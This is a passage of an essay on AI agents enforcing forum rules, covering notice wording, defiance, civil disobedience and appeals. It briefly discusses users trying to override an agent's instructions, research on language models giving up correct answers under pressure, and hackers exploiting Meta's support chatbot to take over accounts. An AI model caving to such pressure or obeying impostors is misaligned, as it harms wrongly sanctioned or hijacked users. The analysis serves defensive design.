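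> The forum's AI system has hidden your post in "What did you cook this weekend?". You can still read and post as usual. Rule 3 reads, "No advertising outside the sales board. This includes links to a business run by your family." You wrote, "My daughter's bakery is now taking orders, link below." You put the same link in three other threads this morning, so we have hidden those posts too. Members voted for this rule because adverts were crowding out conversations. No person has looked at this yet. If we have misunderstood, you can reply in your own words. A volunteer moderator will read your reply and can restore the posts. The rules page lists your other options, including the courts. The four posts count as one strike, which expires in six months. A second strike brings another warning. You are welcome to advertise the bakery on the sales board. Joan Pereira, who runs the forum, is answerable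 for this system.

The second notice is about five times as long. Some people won't finish it, so he learns from the first two lines what has happened and that he can still post. The notice reveals nothing useful to spammers, because it quotes a public rule and leaves out how the agent detects links.

It avoids the word "violation" and doesn't guess at his motives. Given the Twitter survey, an operator should assume he thought the post was fine. It also doesn't claim that the system "understands how frustrating this is", which would be false and probably annoy him.

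### Courtesy and unjust rules

Whatever makes people accept a fair decision might also make them accept an unfair one. *The limits of procedural justice* argues that any tactics research finds to help the police gain compliance need moral and legal scrutiny as well as empirical study. If the gaming company sent each critic of the headset a warm note and a comment box, perceived legitimacy might rise even though the rule would remain just as corrupt.

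Tyler's defenders can answer that this company fails his criteria, since it is neither neutral nor well-meaning. But the gamers don't know that, so the warm notes might still work on them. In the Facebook experiment, people who received the lesson appealed less, which is good only if those who stopped appealing had really broken the rules.

The objection is much stronger against courtesy than against giving reasons. A friendly tone works equally well for any rule, but a notice that quotes the rule and the relevant passage of the post makes a bad rule harder to enforce, because the company would have to write, "We have hidden your post because it criticises a sponsor." The company could lie, but members could compare the false reason with the post.

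Pereira could test her notices for this. She could take 50 correct decisions and 50 that moderators later reversed, write a notice for each in both styles, and ask members who weren't involved whether each decision was right. A good notice should make them more likely to accept the correct decisions and less likely to accept the wrong ones. If it raises acceptance of both, it makes members easier to govern without helping them recognize wrong decisions.

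An accurate notice doesn't make an unjust rule fair, even when the rule is popular. Suppose the members vote that everyone must write in English, and a moderator hides a condolence message that a woman wrote to a friend in Tamil. The notice quotes the rule and her words correctly, and the moderator listens to her kindly, but the message stays hidden. She has received notice, reasons and a chance to answer, but her complaint is about the rule itself. Until the members change it, she may decide to keep writing openly in Tamil.

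## Responding to open defiance

Open defiance is knowingly and visibly refusing to follow a rule or an order after someone has pointed it out. Suppose the woman who wrote her condolences in Tamil posts them again an hour after a moderator hid them. The forum's log now shows a hidden post, a notice and a second copy. It would look the same if she had never opened the notice and thought her first message had failed to upload, so it doesn't show what she knew or meant.

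### Conduct that looks like defiance

At least six kinds of conduct can leave a similar log, and only two of them clearly fit the definition.

| Conduct | Evidence for it | Open defiance? |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstanding | She hadn't opened the notice, or she edited the post in a way that she could think complied | No, because she didn't know |
| Argued disagreement | She disputes the decision but doesn't repost while she waits | No, because she complied |
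| Public protest | She names the rule, admits breaking it, and does so under her usual name where members will see it | Yes |
| Provocation | He breaks whichever rule gets a reaction, and tries another when nobody reacts | Yes |
| Evasion of a ban | A new account resumes a banned member's posts and hides the connection | No, because he conceals it |
| Talking the system out of its decision | He claims a rank or permission that the records don't support, or tries to replace the agent's instructions | Only if he also keeps breaking the rule |

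Software can check some of this evidence, such as whether a member opened the notice before she reposted. That check matters because people often miss notices, as the Twitter survey suggested.

Protest and provocation are hard to tell apart, since a provocateur can claim to be protesting. One test is for a moderator to offer the member a separate thread to argue against the rule. Someone who objects to the rule has a reason to use the thread, while someone who wanted a reaction will probably lose interest. But the test can fail, because a sincere protester may refuse a side thread that nobody reads.

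Evidence of evasion can also mislead. Two members of one household may use the same internet connection and support the same cause, so a moderator should compare the accounts before closing either.

The forum can handle most attempts to manipulate the agent by asking whether the message contains a claim that somebody can check. "That telephone number is mine" does, and so does "Joan said I could", because a volunteer can ask Joan Pereira. Insistence, flattery and invented authority give the agent no reason to change a decision.

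### When punishment makes things worse

A heavier penalty may seem the obvious answer to defiance. But Lawrence Sherman (1993), in *Defiance, Deterrence, and Irrelevance*, argued that punishment can deter offenders, leave them unchanged or make them worse. Sherman, an American criminologist, wanted to explain which happens when. Bouffard and Piquero (2010), in *Defiance Theory and Life Course Explanations of Persistent Offending*, list the four conditions that must hold together before his theory predicts more offending:

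1. The offender thinks the punishment is unfair.
2. He has weak ties to the community.
3. He feels that the punishment condemns him as a person and not just what he did.
4. He refuses to acknowledge the shame it caused him.

If the punished person has strong ties or accepts the shame, the theory predicts that the punishment will deter him or make no difference. On the forum, the person most likely to become defiant is therefore a newcomer whom the agent has wrongly called a spammer. The bakery owner's father has made acquaintances there over three years, so he has more reason not to act on his irritation.

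Bouffard and Piquero tested the theory on 212 men born in Philadelphia in 1945 who had been in contact with the police at least once. Interviewers later asked the men about their first encounter. The outcome was whether they had any further contact with the police.

| How the man saw his first encounter | Men | Further police contact |
|---|---|---|
| Fair | 109 | 52% |
| Unfair, but he had strong ties | 57 | 61% |
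| Unfair or stigmatising, weak ties, accepted the shame | 34 | 79% |
| Unfair or stigmatising, weak ties, denied the shame | 12 | 67% |

Sherman's theory predicts the worst result in the last row, but the third row was worse. After adjustment for race, IQ and earlier misbehaviour, the men in the third row had nearly three times the odds of further contact compared with men who felt fairly treated. The last row can't settle much, since it describes eight men out of twelve. The measures were also crude. Finishing high school counted as having strong ties, and a man who said he had feared nobody's reaction counted as denying shame. A man the police stopped twenty times might also remember the first stop as more unfair than it seemed at the time. The results fit the idea that unfairness and weak ties matter together, but they give little support to the theory's claim about shame.

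Other research suggests that the effect of a penalty depends on how people feel treated. *The Effect of Sanction Severity and Its Interaction With Procedural Justice* followed 763 adults in Dutch detention. Those who experienced harsher conditions misbehaved less afterwards only if they considered their treatment at least neutral. *Reintegrative Shaming, Procedural Justice, and Recidivism* analyses an Australian experiment in which drink-drivers went either to court or to a restorative conference, a meeting about the harm and how to repair it. Which one they went to made no direct difference to reoffending, but drivers reoffended less after either one if it had seemed fair to them and made the law seem more legitimate.

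Two decades after proposing his theory, Sherman (2014) wrote in *Experiments in criminal sanctions* that the reasons similar punishments have such different effects remain "largely unpredictable". Pereira therefore can't use Sherman's four conditions to identify which members will respond with defiance, but they give her a reason to keep words such as "spammer" out of notices, which does no harm if the theory is wrong.

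### Resisting an authority and dismissing it

Drawing mainly on surveys of taxpayers, the Australian social scientist Valerie Braithwaite distinguishes two kinds of defiance. People who show resistant defiance object to how an authority uses its power and want it to behave better, like a shopkeeper who campaigns against an unfair tax. People who show dismissive defiance deny that the authority has any claim on them, like a shopkeeper who pays an adviser to get around the tax and doesn't care what the tax office thinks of him.

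Distinguishing resistant from dismissive defiance is useful to an enforcer if the two respond to different treatment. Murphy (2016), in *Turning defiance into compliance with procedural justice*, surveyed two groups over time: tax offenders and people who had recently dealt with the police. Fair procedure reduced resistant defiance but not dismissive defiance. That makes sense, since a hearing offers something to people who want to be heard but not to people who reject the court.

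Tan and Braithwaite (2018), in *Motivations for Tax Compliance*, found that the same small-business owners in New Zealand cooperated with the tax authority in some circumstances and defied it in others. The forum's moderators should therefore classify what a member did on a particular occasion and avoid recording the member as "dismissive" in his file.

A threat can make people resentful and still work, at least while they think someone is checking. *Deterrence, Coping Styles and Defiance* (Braithwaite and Reinhart, 2013) reports that taxpayers showed resistant defiance when a sense of oppression outweighed their moral reasons to pay, and dismissive defiance when they also tried to take control of what they paid. But people who saw a stronger threat of punishment evaded less tax.

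A member can reject an AI enforcer's authority and still accept the forum's. A man who writes "no machine tells me what to post" may accept the same order from a human volunteer, so passing his case to one removes his objection. If he tells the volunteer that the forum's rules don't apply to him either, further courtesy will probably achieve little, and she will have to restrict his account.

### Persuasion first

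In their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*, Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed that regulators begin with persuasion and keep severe penalties in reserve. *Consequences of Tit-for-Tat Enforcement* (2019) describes their "enforcement pyramid" as a series of escalating sanctions with coercion as the last resort. At the broad base, regulators talk with people and appeal to their sense of responsibility. They move up if someone won't cooperate and move down again when that person does. Most cases should end near the bottom, partly because everybody knows that severe penalties are possible.

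This differs from counting strikes, because the regulator responds to how a person reacts as well as to what he did. The branding rule at Coevorden worked similarly. When the pyramid has no intermediate sanctions, a person can keep defying the regulator, as did the Instagram user who ignored ten restrictions.

John Braithwaite (2018) calls deterrence a weak strategy, to be tried after somewhat less weak ones have failed, and argues that defiance effects exceed deterrence under most conditions. His website, *Responsive regulation*, lists supporting studies, including a systematic review of research on corporate crime, but he is not a neutral compiler because he developed the theory. Nielsen and Parker (2009), in *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, noted that researchers had used much evidence to develop the theory but had rarely tested it as a whole.

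*Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?* (2013) reports that regulators have also found gradual escalation difficult in practice. One reason is that responding to people's reactions requires discretion. A review of the evidence, *Responsive regulation (4)* (2020), doesn't judge the approach good or bad overall, but warns that untrained staff may apply it inconsistently or favour some people over others. An AI agent could follow the steps more evenly, but it is poorly placed to judge whether someone is sorry. On the forum, it should therefore follow fixed triggers, and volunteers should decide when a member has earned a milder response.

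Persuasion also requires a rule that people can come to accept. *Consequences of Tit-for-Tat Enforcement* argues that success depends partly on whether the law matches people's morality. A moderator can explain the advertising rule to a baker's father and expect him to see the point, but she will have more trouble explaining to a grieving friend why a condolence message must be in English.

### Whether people obey machines

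People may defy a machine more readily than a person giving the same order. *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* (Cormier, Newman and colleagues, 2013) asked 27 people to rename computer files by hand, a job designed to be tedious. When participants wanted to stop, either a human experimenter or a small humanoid robot urged them to continue. Eighty-six percent of those urged by the human continued to the end, compared with 46 percent of those urged by the robot. The sample is tiny, but it is striking that nearly half obeyed the robot, often after arguing with it.

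*Employees Adhere More to Unethical Instructions from Human Than AI Supervisors* (Lanz, Briker and Gerpott, 2024) reports four experiments with 1,701 participants, who followed unethical instructions less often from an AI supervisor than from a human one. The first experiment suggested that this was partly because participants attributed less of a mind to the AI.

Operators shouldn't simply want this reluctance gone, because it protects people if someone gives the system corrupt instructions, as the gaming company did. But it means that a member who ignores the agent shows less contempt for the forum than one who ignores a volunteer who upholds the same decision. Neither experiment involved a system that could mute anyone, and people may be less willing to defy one that can.

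### Whether the agent keeps to a correct decision

The agent also has to withstand pressure. Language models often give up correct answers when a user objects, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), just asking "Are you sure?" made models change 4 to 11 percent of their answers. When users asserted something false, models reversed 13 to 27.5 percent of their initially correct judgements.

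*Not One Belief* (2026) reports that, on short factual questions, challenges without any content made correct answers worse but didn't fix wrong ones. By contrast, *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that models with enough space to finish reasoning corrected themselves more than they caved in. An agent that must answer a complaint in one line is therefore most at risk of changing its mind without reconsidering the case.

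The largest of these experiments, *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026), graded 103,939 replies to 200 items under 13 kinds of pressure. The task mattered most, specifically how much work it took for a model to verify the user's claim and whether its training had covered that kind of claim. Removing the task from the statistical analysis worsened a measure of fit by 0.485, compared with 0.139 for the model family and 0.009 for the user's tactic. On difficult puzzles, two models adopted users' wrong answers 19.2 and 12.5 percent of the time with reasoning switched off, and never with maximum reasoning.

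In other studies, the choice of tactic made some difference. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested models that handle images as well as text and found that appeals to authority worked better at first contact, while social pressure worked better under repetition. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found that each of three models was most vulnerable to a different tactic, though simply repeating a challenge was the least effective on all three.

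None of this research tested moderation, but it supports the forum's mandate, which limits the agent to violations it can check from the post and its location, such as a link that appears in four threads. A member can't easily talk the agent out of such a finding. He would have a much better chance by claiming that an insult was a joke between old friends, which the agent can't verify and the mandate leaves to moderators. Still, the agent shouldn't reverse its decisions in conversation. If a member supplies a new fact, a volunteer can decide how much it matters.

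An agent might also make the opposite mistake and punish rude people more. The evidence on this is thin. *Cooking Up Politeness in Human-AI Information Seeking Dialogue* (2026) found that users' politeness affected the length of models' replies. A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), cites one study in which impolite prompts tended to worsen models' performance in English, Chinese and Japanese, and another in which rude prompts slightly improved GPT-4o's score on a multiple-choice test. These results don't show whether rudeness affects penalties. Pereira could test this by taking 100 old violations, adding "you stupid machine" to a random half of the members' replies, and comparing the mutes the agent gives each half. Better still, the software can withhold the replies from the agent when it chooses a sanction.

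### Insulting the enforcer

How an AI system replies to insults may matter. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, examined 777,453 English conversations from 2023, mostly between chatbots and people who were testing them. Attempts to override a model's instructions were concentrated in the first message, while insults and threats built up as the conversation went on. Users were more likely to turn hostile straight after the model apologised. This held in 20 of 23 models. The apologies may not have caused the hostility, since models tend to apologise when they have just failed. But more than half of the genuine apologies in a sample only deflected the problem, and repeated apologies are unlikely to soothe a member whose post stays hidden.

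Insulting a forum's AI agent should not earn a strike. Making it a separate offence would protect the agent's standing, and people need to be able to call an authority stupid. The best argument for a strike is that other members read the thread, and abuse of the software may spread to how members treat each other. But a moderator can already hide a post that spoils a conversation, whoever its target is.

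It would also be hard to enforce. Only 30 percent of the flags for insults to the model and 11.5 percent of the flags for profanity from the word list that Zeng and colleagues used were correct, because people also use the listed words when they quote, joke and write fiction. A language model would be more accurate, but the agent would then be judging complaints about itself, which the forum's rules on conflicts of interest forbid.

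Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), which took effect on 12 November, prohibits some abuse of the company's Claude models. CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026) reports that the policy bans "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" in extreme cases with no discernible purpose, and exempts ordinary frustration, pushback, dark creative themes and the testing of models. Sood (2026), in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*, reports that the main response will be for Claude to end the conversation, and that the policy's wording doesn't mention banning users.

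Those limits would exclude most insults to an enforcer. When a member swears at the system that has just muted her, her obvious purpose is to object. Ending the conversation also doesn't suit an enforcer, because it may cut off the member's only way to challenge a penalty, whereas a chatbot's user is free to go elsewhere.

Nobody has established whether insults can harm a model. If Pereira thinks they might, she can have the software store abusive replies for a moderator without showing them to the agent. This spares the agent without burdening the member, and it stops the agent from arguing back. Insults to the volunteers remain violations because the volunteers have to read them.

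### Room for civil disobedience

The woman who reposts in Tamil may think the rule is unjust and that breaking it openly is the best way to get it changed. The philosopher John Rawls described civil disobedience as a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of law, usually meant to change a law or policy. Those who practise it accept the legal consequences, which shows they respect the law in general.

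Near-perfect enforcement could make this impossible. If the forum's software hides every Tamil message within a second, her refusal isn't public, and other members never see what the rule does to people. Moxie Marlinspike, founder of the messaging service Signal, made a related argument in his 2013 essay *We Should All Have Something to Hide*. Some American states had legalised marijuana and same-sex marriage, and he asked how people could have come to support either if perfect policing had prevented anyone from using the drug or having a same-sex relationship. On this view, societies learn that a law is wrong partly by watching people break it without harm.

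One reply is that a forum isn't a state, because its members can vote against a rule and complain about it elsewhere without going to prison. That is a good reply for Pereira's forum, though a minority who write in Tamil can lose every vote. It is weaker for a platform where people can't vote and can't easily leave.

Most of what an AI enforcer stops, such as publishing a stranger's address, does not deserve tolerance. This supports strict enforcement only of rules that prevent serious harm.

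Another reply is that civil disobedience depends on enforcement. In the American civil rights movement, protesters drew attention to unjust laws by getting arrested. Lax enforcement is also a poor safeguard, because it mostly spares people who are lucky or have friends among the moderators. But this reply works only when the authority punishes an act that others can see, and a filter that blocks the act prevents both the protest and the arrest.

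The forum should keep disobedience visible, even if it enforces the rule every time. When a moderator hides a post under the English-only rule, the thread can show a line with the rule's number, and the author can add a sentence in English about why she broke it. The software should never block posts in another language, and the prompt that shows a member the rule before she posts should let her go ahead. Private details and threats need different treatment, since repeating them would repeat the harm.

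### A procedure for defiance

The forum's agent can follow five steps without first working out why a member is refusing:

1. Stop any continuing harm by the mildest means that works. This usually means hiding the post. If that isn't enough, mute the member until a moderator takes the case, and never for more than 24 hours.
2. State the rule and the route of appeal once. Where EU law requires a statement of reasons for each hidden copy, ordinary software can send a short standard one.
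3. Add nothing to the penalty for criticism, for insults to the agent or for a dare.
4. Do not argue. Store replies for the moderator, and alert her at once if one contains a fact that could change the decision.
5. Pass the case to a person at the third repost after the notice, at the first mute, or when the member says she is protesting against a rule, whichever comes first.

A spammer can claim to be protesting in order to reach a person sooner. He gains very little, because the agent keeps hiding his posts while he waits.

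Suppose the agent hides a member's post on Monday evening and the member opens the notice. On Tuesday he posts it six more times in less than an hour, writing "Go on, ban me" under each copy.

The agent hides every copy. It alerts the volunteers at the third, but they are all at work. The sixth copy puts him above five prohibited posts an hour, so the scale of penalties allows a mute. Hiding isn't enough, because each copy alerts everyone who follows the thread before the agent can remove it. The agent mutes him and tells him how long the mute can last and how to write to the moderators. It doesn't answer the dare, since it can't ban anyone and shouldn't make a penalty heavier because somebody asked for it.

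The forum should record the user's whole run of copies as one strike, because he decided only once to ignore the notice and the mute has already dealt with the number of copies. If each copy counted separately, he would have seven strikes by three o'clock, two more than it takes to face a ban.

A volunteer reads the case at half past five. In the first version, a user's post advertises phone cases. He joined three weeks ago, and his only other posts are two questions about headphones. He put copies of the advertisement in the six busiest threads and wrote nothing about the rule. When the volunteer asks why he kept going, he sends her a price list. She extends his mute to seven days, the longest the scale allows for this. If a new account posts the same advertisement on Wednesday, that is evasion, and the moderators can close the account once they have checked that it is his.

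In the second version, the post invites people to a free repair café, where volunteers mend broken radios. The member, who has been on the forum for six years, put all six copies in a thread about the rules. Under each she wrote that she knew it broke the advertising rule, that the rule shouldn't cover free events, and that they could ban her if they liked. The agent has treated her exactly as it treated the man with the phone cases. Her second strike stands too, because otherwise the moderators would have to decide which causes deserve an exemption.

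The volunteer then offers to restore her argument without the link and to put an exception for free events to a vote. The mute ends that evening if she agrees to stop posting the link until the vote; otherwise it can continue, as his did. He could have had the same offer if he had wanted to argue that phone cases belong in every thread. If the members approve the exception, the moderators should cancel both of her strikes, because the forum would no longer want to prevent what she did.

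## Hearing appeals and measuring errors

The woman who posted about the repair café could write to a volunteer with the power to lift her mute. Some people who lost accounts on much larger platforms in 2026 say they could reach only software.

### Locked out of Facebook and Instagram

Jasmine Ault of Toronto had used Facebook for 20 years when Meta closed her account and two Instagram accounts on 24 September 2026. According to The Canadian Press' *Canadian says Meta won't let her talk to a human* (2026), the company said only that her Facebook account "doesn't follow our rules". She requested a review, and a chatbot told her it had been unsuccessful. She then paid for a verified account, which Meta says includes help from human agents, but still didn't reach one.

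SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026), a blog post comparing the coverage, adds details from CBC News. Ault stayed up for about 26 hours trying to appeal, and learned within minutes of pressing the button that her case was closed. The "enhanced support" she bought for US$14.99 was another chatbot, which told her she had used up her support interactions.

Most of this comes from Ault. Meta didn't respond to CBC and referred The Canadian Press to a support blog post. Ault suspects a hacker, because she found a record of suspicious logins and Meta had linked her phone number to someone in India. Nobody outside Meta knows whether she is right, whether software or a person closed the accounts, or whether an employee ever read her request. A refusal within minutes suggests software, but a human reviewer who spends thirty seconds on each case could also refuse that quickly.

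The New York Times had described similar cases in July. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) retells the case of Camille Hanson, who teaches English from Portugal to nearly a million followers. Meta accused her of fraud and deception. A week after she appealed, it rejected the appeal and told her, "You cannot request another review of this decision." Notebookcheck, a technology site, reports that Meta never said which post was the problem. Athenia Rodney, who runs a Juneteenth group in New York, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers seized them. She sent identity documents, complained to a federal agency and wrote to Meta's staff on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until the Times intervened.

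Meta denies that its AI is worse than people. A spokesman said that its new tools make 13 percent fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10 percent more violations. He also said that older tools had banned all five accounts the Times asked about. According to Notebookcheck, Meta also says that humans handle these decisions. But Constantin describes Meta's announcement in March that AI would take over more of the bans and appeals, which is hard to reconcile with that claim.

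These cases show that Meta's appeal process failed to correct some bans that Meta reversed once a reporter asked about them. An ordinary appeal should have prompted the same response. Because journalists choose striking cases, these can't show how common wrongful bans are.

### Rights to a review in Europe

Hanson runs her business from Portugal and so has rights that Ault lacks. The Digital Services Act protects users in the EU, wherever the platform has its headquarters. Under Article 20, in the text published by the Council of the European Union, an online platform must:

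- accept complaints electronically and free of charge for at least six months after telling the user about its decision
- handle them diligently and without arbitrariness, and reverse a decision without undue delay if the complaint gives sufficient grounds
- send a reasoned answer that mentions the user's other remedies
- have qualified staff supervise these answers, and not decide them "solely on the basis of automated means"

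The right covers removed or demoted posts, suspended or closed accounts, and lost payments. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform refused to act.

The last requirement is open to interpretation. A manager who reads monthly statistics arguably supervises the complaint system, but software alone would still produce each answer. A person must therefore contribute to each one, and the Act's preamble refers to human review where platforms use automated means. Neither the requirement nor the preamble specifies how long the reviewer must spend or what she must see. A second AI system refused the Toronto nurse's appeal after four minutes, which would violate the requirement even on its weakest reading.

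If Hanson loses her complaint, Article 21 lets her take the dispute to any body that an EU country has certified as independent and expert. This is free or nearly free for her. The platform pays the body's fees if she wins, and if she loses, she doesn't pay the platform's costs unless she manifestly acted in bad faith. The body must normally decide within 90 days, or 180 if the dispute is highly complex. Its decision doesn't bind either side, so she could win and remain locked out. She may also go to court at any stage. If a platform tells an EU user she can't request another review, that can be true only of the platform's own procedure.

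Both articles exempt small companies, so Pereira's forum can design its own appeals.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, applies beyond platforms. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Closing an account that provides someone's living probably qualifies, though hiding an advert hardly does. The article allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises them with safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Where the operator relies on a contract or consent, the person still has the right to have a human intervene, to give her point of view and to contest the result.

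Whether the GDPR's rule on automated decisions applies depends on how courts read the word "solely". In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. In the same year an Amsterdam appeal court sided with drivers whose accounts Uber had closed, because it found the human part in those decisions little more than symbolic. Having an employee click "confirm" may therefore not be enough to take a decision outside the rule. The law may also change, since the Council of the European Union's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) shows that governments were negotiating amendments to the GDPR in February.

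Couriers and drivers have stronger protection, at least in law. The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, rather than only review it after a complaint. The company must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect and answer a request for review within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the company must correct it or, if that is impossible, offer compensation. It must also take steps to prevent a repeat, which can mean modifying the system or switching it off. The staff who oversee the system must have the authority to override it, and the company may not dismiss them for doing so.

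EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. A directive binds governments, so a courier whose country missed the deadline generally can't enforce it directly against a private delivery company. She can ask a court to interpret existing national law in line with the directive, and she can still rely on Article 22.

### Choices in an appeal procedure

Poynter's *A hyperlocal news page falls victim to Facebook's AI* (2026) quotes Michael McConnell of the Oversight Board, who writes that banned users often find the appeal mechanisms "opaque, impractical or unavailable". Each of these failures has a different cause, so an operator has several choices to get right.

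Someone who can't log in must be able to appeal. This matters most to victims of hacking. If a hacker posts something vile from Rodney's account, a reviewer who looks only at the post will find a real violation and uphold the ban. The reviewer also needs the login records to find out who posted it. AARP, an American organisation for older people, describes a reader who had to turn her face from side to side in front of her phone's camera and then got a refusal within minutes. A face check like this can show that the right person is appealing, but not whether she broke a rule.

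Some users need help with an appeal. *This Toronto woman was kicked off Instagram and she doesn't know why* (Foran, 2026) reports on a mother who tried to get her daughter back on Instagram. An operator can let someone else help if the account's owner agrees.

The person appealing should see the same post, rule and facts as the reviewer, and be able to add more facts. In Brazil, Meta's AI flagged three job listings on the Facebook page of a small newspaper, Gazeta de Vargem Grande, as fraudulent, and Meta suspended the page, which had 45,000 followers. According to LatAm Journalism Review's *Meta's AI support leaves deplatformed journalists talking to a machine*, the newspaper's managers said they had verified the vacancies with the companies before publishing them. A letter from an employer could settle such a case, which a reviewer could not do by rereading the listings. Yet in the Oversight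 Board's *Public Comments Portal*, one user complains that Meta's appeal form has no space for a written response. The Oversight Board (2026) has since called for such a space in its principles on account bans.

Whether a sanction should wait for the appeal depends on how much harm the delay would cause. If every appeal restored the post, a spammer would appeal every removal and get two more days of advertising. If no sanction waited, a 24-hour mute would usually end before anyone ruled on the appeal, and a user who won could get back an account whose data the platform had already deleted. The operator should keep a post hidden if that prevents harm, but postpone anything it can't undo. Meta told Hanson that it would permanently delete all her information. It should delete nothing until the time for every appeal has run out.

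Appeal courts usually defer to the trial judge about facts because the judge saw the witnesses. An AI enforcer has no such advantage over a volunteer who can read the same post. The volunteer should therefore judge the case afresh and record her verdict before the software shows her the agent's reasoning. She will know from the appeal that the agent found a violation, but Pereira can make this less obvious by putting appeals in the same queue as complaints about posts that the agent left up.

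Appeal deadlines have to bind the operator as well as the user. AARP reports that Meta's users have 180 days to appeal a suspension. Talon Doak, a music producer in Calgary, appealed at once when Instagram disabled his business account on an accusation that included child sexual exploitation. He expected an answer in a day or two, but had heard nothing after about 130 days, according to CTV News' *Albertans among users frustrated over suspended Instagram accounts*. A promise to answer is worth little unless the operator faces a consequence for missing the deadline, and the simplest consequence is that the sanction lapses.

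Reversing a sanction also requires correcting whatever caused it. Slashdot, a technology news site, relays a 2025 BBC report about a woman who lost her dress shop's Instagram account. Meta restored her accounts after the BBC asked about them, then suspended her personal one again five minutes later. If a system acts on a list of suspicious devices, for example, restoring an account without correcting the list can lead to the same ban.

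Abiri argues that remedies should fix rules as well as outcomes. Suppose the forum's agent hides a charity's thank-you note as advertising because it names a sponsor. The volunteer who restores it should also search for and restore other thank-you notes hidden under the same rule, and cancel the resulting strikes, without waiting for complaints. Pereira can then correct the agent's instructions and add the note to the old cases on which she tests each new model.

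The forum's procedure follows from these choices:

| Question | The forum's answer |
|---|---|
| Who may appeal? | The member, a helper she names, or anyone whose report the forum rejected |
| How long do they have? | Six months |
| How do they appeal? | In their own words, with any documents, on the forum or by email |
| What happens meanwhile? | The post stays hidden, its strike doesn't count and nobody deletes anything |
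| Who decides? | A volunteer who had no part in the decision, or a panel of members for a ban |
| By when? | One day for a mute, three for a hidden post, seven for a ban |
| What if the forum is late? | The sanction lapses, but threats and private details stay hidden |
| What follows a reversal? | The forum cancels the strike, corrects any public accusation and checks similar cases |

### What a human reviewer adds

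More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta, among other things, to let humans review appeals. Human reviewers can help a great deal, but research on how people use a machine's advice gives reason to doubt that having them is enough.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested it in 2023 with 27 radiologists who read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 percent of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20 percent when it was wrong. Even the very experienced ones fell from 82 to 46 percent. A 2012 review by Kate Goddard and colleagues, mostly of medical research, estimated that wrong advice from a computer raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 percent.

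However, people may not defer to machines any more than they defer to other people. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with civil servants, and found that participants followed an algorithm's prediction no more readily than the same prediction from a human expert. If so, reviewers would still defer to the first verdict if it came from a colleague instead of a machine. Hiding the first verdict until reviewers have recorded their own would address the problem in both cases.

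None of these experiments involved appeals, where the user's objection may make a reviewer more careful. But a human reviewer can still confirm the ban. The BBC report describes a man who appealed for a month until, as the BBC understood it, a human moderator double-checked his case and concluded that he had broken a policy.

Time is probably a bigger obstacle than psychology, since nobody can read a letter from an employer in the few seconds that contract moderators have for each decision. Platforms answer that they have too many users for anything slower, which can be checked against the European Commission's figures. In 2026 the Commission reported that people in the EU had contested about 165 million decisions through platforms' own complaint systems over two years. At ten minutes each, these complaints would take 27.5 million hours, or about 8,000 people working full-time for those two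 years. That work would be spread over many platforms, and Blackwell cites a Meta figure of 40,000 for that company's safety and security staff alone. Many complaints also come from obvious spammers and need less than ten minutes.

People are inconsistent as well as slow, even when they are trained judges who hold hearings. *Refugee Roulette*, a 2007 study of American asylum rulings by Jaya Ramji-Nogales and colleagues, found that one judge in Miami granted asylum to 5 percent of Colombian applicants and another in the same building to 88 percent. Language models are inconsistent too, but an operator can measure their inconsistency more easily.

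Meta's claim of 13 percent fewer mistakes may therefore be true, but it doesn't make appeals to a person less necessary. If staff are wrong in 10 percent of cases, the new tools would be wrong in 8.7 percent, which still leaves many decisions to correct. The comparison also presumably concerns first decisions, made before anyone has heard from the user. On appeal, she can add what she knows, and a human reviewer can telephone the employer or notice that the login came from another continent.

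Pereira can test whether her volunteer reviewers are checking decisions by slipping 50 old ones that are known to be wrong into the appeals, without saying which they are, and counting how many get reversed. If the volunteers reverse 45, the review works, but if they reverse only 20, it needs more time or better information, and she shouldn't advertise it as a safeguard.

### When a second AI review is defensible

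A second AI system can answer an appeal at night, which is valuable to someone whose mute will end before a volunteer wakes up. However, the research on correlated errors showed that a second model can repeat the first one's mistakes.

Suppose 500 people appeal and 200 of them were wrongly sanctioned. If the second model repeats 60 percent of the first one's errors, it upholds 120 of the 200 wrong sanctions and overturns 80. If it also overturns 5 percent of the 300 correct sanctions, it restores 15 posts that should have stayed hidden. If the model's decision were final, 120 innocent people would have no further appeal. But if the model can only restore posts, and a human reviewer reads every appeal it rejects, 80 innocent people get their posts back within seconds and the reviewer has 405 appeals to read instead of 500.

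That arrangement suits mild sanctions but not cases involving threats or private details, where a few wrong restorations could do serious harm. In the EU, Article 20 seems to require human involvement even when an appeal succeeds, so an employee would have to confirm each restoration.

The second system also shouldn't decide who owns an account. In May 2026, according to Constantin, hackers used Meta's AI customer-service chatbot against 34,000 Instagram accounts. If a chatbot can return accounts to their owners, a convincing impostor can use it to take them over. The second system can instead collect the evidence and freeze the account against further changes while a person checks the requester's identity.

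### Why reversal rates are not error rates

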